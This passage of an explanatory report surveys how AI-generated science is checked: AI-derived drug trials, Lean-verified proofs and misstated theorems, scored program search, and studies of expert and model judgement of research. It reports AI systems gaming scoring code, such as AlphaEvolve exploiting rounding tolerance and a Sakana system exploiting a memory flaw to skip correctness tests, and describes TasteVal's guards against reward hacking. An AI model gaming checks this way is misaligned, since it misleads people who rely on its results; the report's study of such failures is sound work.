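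*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint was the share of patients with at least one adverse event, which was 83% (15 of 18) on the highest dose and 71% (12 of 17) on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

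The result that attracted attention was a secondary one, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but judging from the two intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The trial also compared three dosing schedules with placebo, so there were three opportunities for a good result to arise by chance.

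Dropouts add to the uncertainty. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Lung capacity is a proxy for how patients feel and how long they live, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the trial's quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive". The results justify a larger trial, but they are weak evidence that the drug works.

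*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the larger trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, with the yearly decline in lung capacity as the primary endpoint. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose on 9 September. A full year of data on every patient can't arrive before late 2027, and designing the molecule faster would not have shortened the 52 weeks of treatment.

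The trial of a competing drug, admilparant, shows how hard it is to get a clear answer in this disease. It had about 1,255 patients, nearly four times as many as rentosertib's will have. In October 2026, admilparant's developer announced that the lower dose had significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity over a year, but that the higher dose's effect was not statistically significant (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*).

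### Success rates, costs and durations

Drug developers divide trials into three phases. In phase 1, they usually give a drug to a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find out whether it is safe and how the body handles it. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in patients, and in phase 3, they test the benefit in enough patients to convince a regulator.

The table combines historical averages from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen's *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016) with the best-known figures for AI-derived drugs, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024. The costs are in 2013 dollars and come from confidential company records that outsiders can't check.

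| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per drug tested | $25 million | $59 million | $255 million |
| Average time until the next stage | 20 months | 30 months | 31 months |
| Share of all drugs that advance | 60% | 36% | 62% |
| Success rate of AI-derived drugs | 88% (21 of 24) | About 40% | Too few results |

Cancer drugs do worse in clinical trials. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases together take 10.8 years and cost $671 million, including failed drugs and the cost of capital, and that a drug has less than a 5% chance of passing all three.

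The phase 1 success rate for AI-derived drugs looks high compared with the historical range of 40–65% given by Jayatunga and colleagues, but it is based on only 24 drugs, so the true rate could be as low as about 68%. Most of the molecules labelled "AI-derived" before 2020 were existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, and a drug that people have already taken is less likely to fail a safety trial. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

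More recent data point the same way. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials and sells health data, found that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small and young companies succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, and that these drugs did better than those from similar companies that didn't use AI. This comparison is fairer, but companies that adopt AI may differ in other ways, such as which diseases they work on.

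Evidence on phase 2 is much scarcer. In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials by December 2025. IntuitionLabs gives their totals as 60 through phase 1 and only 8 through phase 2. Even if ten drugs had finished phase 2 and four had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so no one can yet tell whether AI has improved or worsened the odds.

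### Why a safe drug may not work

Phase 1 trials usually enroll healthy volunteers, so they can't show whether a drug treats a disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference between the phase 1 and phase 2 success rates to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and software has become good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. Phase 2 tests the theory that blocking a particular target will help patients, and if that theory is wrong, the drug will fail even if the molecule is well designed.

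BenevolentAI used its knowledge graph to choose the target for its own drug, BEN-2293, an eczema treatment applied to the skin. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the drug met its safety goal but missed its goals for itch and inflammation, according to IntuitionLabs. Baricitinib had started from a much stronger position because doctors already knew that it reduced inflammation in people.

Early signs of benefit can also mislead. In a phase 2 trial of REC-994, Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. But Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to limited efficacy.

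The historical averages in the table imply trial costs of roughly $965 million per approved drug, given that about 90% of drugs that pass phase 3 win approval. If the phase 1 success rate rose to 88% and nothing else changed, that figure would fall by only 7%, to about $900 million, because most of the extra drugs that passed phase 1 would fail in the more expensive later phases. The same proportional improvement in phase 2, from 36% to 52%, would save 17%, because it would reflect better choices about which drugs to put into phase 3.

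AI can also make trials more efficient, though so far the gains are small. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated that an AI agent for monitoring trials could save about ten weeks and up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials of a cancer drug, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). Ten weeks is about 4% of the five years that phases 2 and 3 take on average.

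Larger savings would have to come from better proxies. Twelve weeks of lung measurements, for example, are useful only to the extent that they predict the measurements over a full year. Developers can find out how well a test predicts only by comparing its results with those of finished trials, including trials of drugs that did badly on the test. Few companies would pay for a trial of a drug that looks unpromising, so such trials are rare.

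## Proofs and programs that a machine can check

Once someone has written a proof in a language that computers can read, a proof checker can test every step, and if they all pass, the theorem is true. A large clinical trial, by contrast, takes years and gives only a statistical answer. Mathematicians have had proof checkers for decades, but translating a proof into the required form (formalising it) took so much labour that few did it. AI systems now do most of this work, and in 2026 they produced machine-checked proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

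### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the proof checker used for most of the recent results.

Take the theorem 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). The proof is then:

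2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Each step of a formal proof applies a rule or a definition, and a program can confirm this by comparing symbols. Harder theorems depend on thousands of earlier ones, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, treats them all the same way. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

This means that readers don't have to trust the author. An AI model can guess, make errors and try many approaches that fail before it finds a proof, and none of that matters if the kernel accepts the result. Readers do have to trust the kernel, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions a recent kernel bug of the kind that can let a false theorem through. One defence is to check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel.

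Lean also lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), a talk on how to state a very long theorem in Lean, openly uses an axiom that lets users omit any proof. This was reasonable because the goal was only to write down the statement, but with the same axiom Lean would also accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files to show which safeguards catch which tricks. Lean reports a successful build for all seven, even though five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and, in one, 1 counts as a prime number.

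| What the file contains | Files | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | No problem to expose |
| An extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof | 2 | A command that lists the axioms used |
| An instruction that makes Lean skip the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel on the finished file |
| Misleading definitions | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |

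Software can deal with the axioms and the skipped kernel check. But the misleading definitions passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, because the proofs in those files are valid.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

Some results hardly need a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first (Terence Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

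In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false, in a post that gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. He had used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample with three variables. To check such a map, one works out the determinant, sees that the variables cancel, and finds two points that the map sends to the same place, which no reversible map can do. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for verifying the counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms it in Isabelle, another proof checker, and notes that a Lean version appeared on the day of the announcement.

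The counterexample came without an explanation, and mathematicians could be certain that the conjecture was false long before they understood why. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen worked out why the counterexample contains the terms it does, but not why those terms have their coefficients.

A historical question turned out to be almost as easy to check. Many websites rely on elliptic curves from a US government standard published in 2000. Valsorda, a cryptographer, explains that the curves' parameters come from arbitrary "seed" numbers, apparently supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had picked ones that gave it a backdoor. In 2023, Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

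In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda then reproduced the result. Each seed is 160 bits long, so someone who tried a billion starting times would have less than one chance in 10<sup>39</sup> of hitting a given seed by luck. The match therefore settles where the seeds came from. It also makes a backdoor much less plausible, but that is an inference about the NSA's intent, which no calculation can check directly.

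VP ≠ VNP is a claim about every possible way of doing a calculation, and there are infinitely many, so testing examples could not settle it. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, and both extend to larger tables. There are quick methods for the determinant, but VP ≠ VNP implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which a headline from Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* called "dual proofs". Both came with Lean versions, so people can rely on the theorem without first following either argument.

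The classification of finite simple groups was already a theorem, but few people could claim to have checked its proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Axiom, puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that formalised the theorem in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

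Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. One affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the error by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A human reader may accept a step because it looks right and an expert wrote it, but Lean's kernel checks every step against its logical rules.

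Checking a very long proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. The check still took far fewer resources than a clinical trial, and anyone with a similar machine can repeat it.

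In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines long, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), and the Lean community and independent researchers confirmed it. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) also reports complaints that the manuscript was rushed and hard to follow. Those complaints matter to anyone who wants to learn from the proof, but they don't make the theorem less certain.

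### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Put more formally, for every number *N* there is a *p* such that *p* is greater than *N* and both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Here is an attempt to state and prove it in Lean:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
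  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The proof is one line long and valid, but the theorem misstates the conjecture because it uses an arrow, which means "if … then". The theorem is that for every *N* there is a *p* such that, *if* *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. The proof picks *p* = 0. Zero is never greater than *N*, so the condition is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't use any facts about primes. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since the nineteenth century.

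One way to catch the mistake is to change 2 to 1. The claim would then be that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime, which is false because one number in each pair is even and 2 is the only even prime. Yet the same one-line proof still works. Another way is to try to use the theorem. The real conjecture would guarantee a pair of twin primes above a million, but the faulty version does not.

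Buzzard gives an example in which the mistake makes the statement harder to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a careless statement of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because an AI system searching for any proof that Lean accepts may well find one.

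A Lean file can also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume so. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. The code still has some value. OpenAI's mathematicians, or anyone else, can extend it to the main theorem, and a kernel would have caught the sign error that has already forced the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

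The statement may be short and still depend on a lot of code. The file with Axiom's statement of the classification draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need about 118 years to read all 43.1 million lines, but less than a week to read the 5,600. The kernel therefore makes almost all of the reading unnecessary, but as of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have read the 5,600 lines that remain.

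He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed. If one of the sporadic groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. A definition like that would add groups to the list without making the theorem false, so the proof could still pass.

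In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) connected a library like Axiom's to another library to formalise a famous result about the largest sporadic group. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked, so that later theorems inherit the uncertainty. A library can also change after someone has checked it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that people still need to verify whether its formal statements match the originals.

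In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the idea of a vast formal library but expect a rushed one to do "lasting damage". That seems right to the extent that others build on the library, because a misleading definition at its base could affect thousands of theorems, while one in a single paper harms that paper's readers.

### The Yang–Mills theorem

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory exists in this sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written, computer-checked proof of existence, but not of the mass gap.

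Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before its release. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal one. They didn't need to go through the logic of the proof's 1,147 pages.

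On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed, so the theory's existence is proved. The kernel's approval of the original theorem would not have been enough to show this. The committee wrote that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

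A theorem of this kind can be too weak, as a simpler theory shows. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove that a free field in four dimensions, one whose particles never interact, satisfies a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories. Suppose someone announced a proof of Yang–Mills theory, but the formal theorem stated only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms. The free field would be enough to prove that theorem, even though the carriers of the strong force interact with one another. The theorem also has to specify which theory it is about. OpenAI's theorem may not have had this gap, but any test of it has to rule out such substitutes.

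Lean accepts any name for a theorem, so the name doesn't show what has been proved. In July 2025 someone posted a 9,250-line Lean file on the Lean community's forum, in a thread called *New Member* (2025), with a final theorem named "yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap". The author said the file had no added axioms or placeholders. But it rested on a framework the author had invented, so a reader would first have to check whether "gauge field" in the file meant what physicists mean by it.

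Physicists had long assumed that the theory exists, so Huxiu describes OpenAI's proof as strengthening a belief they already held. Some critics thought OpenAI had oversold the result. A proof of the mass gap would tell physicists more, but that problem was still open in late November.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A kernel has no information about who came up with an idea. The mathematician Olga Holtz made the same point in September about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, writing that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit", according to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had asked whether private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool had influenced that proof, much as Mestre wondered about his team's conversations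 with Claude. The proof is valid whatever the answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that the published material narrowed OpenAI's original claim, so here too people had to compare the theorem with the press release.

The five experts had held back OpenAI's material while they examined it, and some physicists objected. They still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but decided that the field should set such a policy. They released everything else they had, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew of. They are now recruiting more experts, because the proofs arrive faster than five people can work out what they establish.

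### Programs that compete for a score

The goal in many useful problems is to find the best design or the fastest program rather than a proof, and a computer can measure how good each attempt is. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for solutions to such problems. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. A language model suggests changes to the code, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. The cycle can repeat thousands of times without anyone reading the code.

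One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The scoring program checks that no circles overlap or stick out, and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that come from applying a well-known 1969 method twice. Anyone can confirm that the method works by expanding its formulas. Later systems need fewer attempts. ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, beat AlphaEvolve's circle record after trying about 150 programs.

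A score shows that one candidate is better than another, but not that it is the best possible. It also depends entirely on the scoring program, just as a proof depends on its formal statement. Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems, wrote in November 2025 that it was extremely good at finding flaws in the scoring code. In one problem, he and his co-authors wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Because computers round off decimals, their code accepted distances that differed by a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve met this test by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

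If five corners lie within a billionth of a unit of one another at the top of a circle, and five more are equally close together at the bottom, the distances from any top corner to the five bottom ones differ by at most a billionth. A program with that margin of error treats those distances as equal, and the same is true of the distances from any bottom corner to the top ones. The program would therefore give full marks to ten points that don't solve the problem. Exact arithmetic or a minimum distance between corners would close the loophole, but somebody has to notice it first. Tao said that designing a scoring program without such loopholes took considerable human effort.

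The same thing can happen with commercial software. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that another of its systems had made programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that some of the programs didn't do the required work, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the scoring code used memory, which let it avoid the test for correct answers. Speed was easy to measure and the measurements were real, but the check that the programs still did their job had failed.

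Errors in a scoring program can also lower the scores of good answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of AI models on 50 unpublished research problems, which physicists contributed along with their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the organisers showed it the official solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the solutions. It was usually right, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now each day gives Astra one of his old papers to check, and it has comments on almost all of them.

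## Checking by expert reading

Journals, funding bodies and research managers decide what to publish or fund by asking experts to read it. Most research never goes through a proof checker or a clinical trial. Reading takes hours instead of years and works on any kind of claim, including claims about what would be worth studying next. But it is hard to know how far to trust the readers' opinions, because there is usually no known right answer to compare them with. A few recent experiments on AI-generated research have provided one, mostly by having people carry out ideas that others had only read.

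### Ideas before and after testing

In the best-known of these experiments, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from people and which from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded. The researchers and Claude worked on the same topics, and a language model rewrote every idea in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI's ideas by their prose.

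Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly lower for feasibility, though the last difference could easily be due to chance.

Of the 49 human writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, so it may not have been their best. The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. When Si and his co-authors used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over nearly 300 reviews, scores this noisy can still show that one group of ideas looks more novel than another, but they are almost useless for judging a single idea.

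In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The AI ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality all fell significantly more from their original levels than the human ideas' scores did. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

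The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether anyone had the idea before. Perhaps the reviewers who saw only the ideas gave credit for ambition or unfamiliar wording, which seem less impressive in a finished paper with modest results. The first reviewers had favoured the wrong side, and it took at least 4,300 hours of expert labour on 43 ideas to find that out.

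Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by language-model agents with the work of human researchers in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The agents' main difficulty was turning a field's current directions into concrete approaches, more than finding those directions. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to human papers from 2026 in presentation and furthest behind them in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

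This comparison probably favours people, since an idea in a finished paper has usually survived its authors' own experiments, and "expected success" is only an expectation. But the result fits with what Si and his co-authors found. The AI proposals come closest to human work in presentation, which is what a reader sees first.

### Copied ideas

A proposal can also look original because the reader doesn't know the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for existing work resembling each one. For 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method matched an existing paper's step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. The documents didn't credit their sources, and automatic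 plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

The sample was only 50 documents, so the true share for those systems could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%. The measured share may also be too low, because experts can miss a source that exists. The reviewers in the 2024 study scored ideas without searching for sources, so some of the AI's high novelty scores may have gone to copied ideas.

Models can't yet replace expert readers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and concluded that even the leading models don't judge novelty reliably.

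### Choosing between safety proposals

Anyone who wants AI systems to do AI safety research needs to know whether those systems can tell a good project from a poor one. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of this ability. AI researchers call judging proposals a fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria of success and competent experts may disagree.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

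At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall and 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, which is the human score on the clearest cases.

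Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and no other model did measurably better than chance. Fable 5's score could be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill.

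When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This inconsistency is evidence against the idea that the models scored low because they judged proposals better than the researchers did. The scores alone can't rule that out, because the answer key is only a set of expert opinions. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite being instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test had only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

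In the recorded discussions, 37% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or because the text or the task was unclear. More care or knowledge might have fixed these. In another 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment could settle but reading can't. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and even an experiment might not resolve that.

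Some of the misreading may be due to haste. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the post about *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair objection to treating the 77% as a measure of experts at their best. The same model also wrote all the proposals and had already filtered out its weaker ones, and choosing between two decent proposals is harder than choosing between a good one and a hopeless one.

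### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

Two months later, a different test seemed to give the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each problem was outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer could score success automatically. The model being tested described an experiment, a second AI agent carried it out and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next, without writing any code itself. It could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics chip.

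Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They measured how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best expert, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

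Because only the score counted, Jaffe and Sherburn had to guard against reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. The models could see their results on one set of data, but a held-out test set determined their final score. An AI auditor examined every run, people confirmed the cases it flagged, and the researchers discarded those submissions. The auditor flagged none of the leading models' final submissions.

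Both tests included Claude Opus 5, so a difference in models can't explain the contrast with *TASTE*. On *TASTE*, it scored no better than chance at picking the proposal researchers preferred. On four *TasteVal* problems, its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best expert.

*TASTE* tests whether a model can judge which project is worth doing. The model has to answer once, from the text, without any feedback. In *TasteVal*, by contrast, somebody has already chosen the problem, and the model can use the result of each experiment to correct its ideas about the next. A researcher who picks the better of two experiments only 60% of the time will be wrong in two cases out of five if she must commit to one. If she can run both and compare their scores, she will nearly always end up with the better one, though this takes some extra computing time. A model with mediocre judgement can do very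 well under those conditions, especially if it keeps trying.

Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of the feedback on four problems. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and withheld the data for estimating it. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version. But a drop of about half is what one would expect if the models depend heavily on the score. The models responded by building their own tests, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

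The models could predict the results of experiments to some extent. In 1,173 cases, they predicted an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the limit set by random variation between runs. This task is much narrower than predicting which research programme will matter in five years, and the models had recent examples from the same problem to work from.

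People were still better at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also invented little. An AI reviewer found no components new to the literature in 540 of their submissions, but it found none in the human submissions either.

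Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the problems easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes, and they acknowledge that *TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. The two tests are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that models can pursue a measurable goal very well, as agents that improve alignment scores do, and still judge poorly which goals to pursue, so it would be risky to infer the second skill from the first.

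### AI-written papers that passed review

Peer reviewers read a finished paper, which should be easier to judge than a proposal because it contains results. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana AI sent three papers written entirely by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe the system in a paper of the same name.

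When Sakana's own researchers went through the papers, they found embarrassing citation errors. For instance, the system credited the LSTM, a standard type of neural network, to a 2016 work instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. The researchers also judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions than its workshops do. A wrong citation doesn't make an experiment wrong, but the paper passed with an error about something nearly every reviewer in the field would know.

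Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report more of the failed attempts alongside the successful one. They chose four ideas with advice from researchers whose earlier work the ideas drew on, then tried to turn them into machine-learning papers using AI agents. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why a certain method doesn't reliably detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

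Three AI reviewers and one human expert read the paper. One AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong accept, and found no significant weaknesses. Another gave it a 4, a borderline accept, and listed several, including the use of a non-standard version of the method and concerns about calibration. Both reported the same high confidence. The human reviewer also gave it a 4, with less confidence, and thought the comparisons were too weak.

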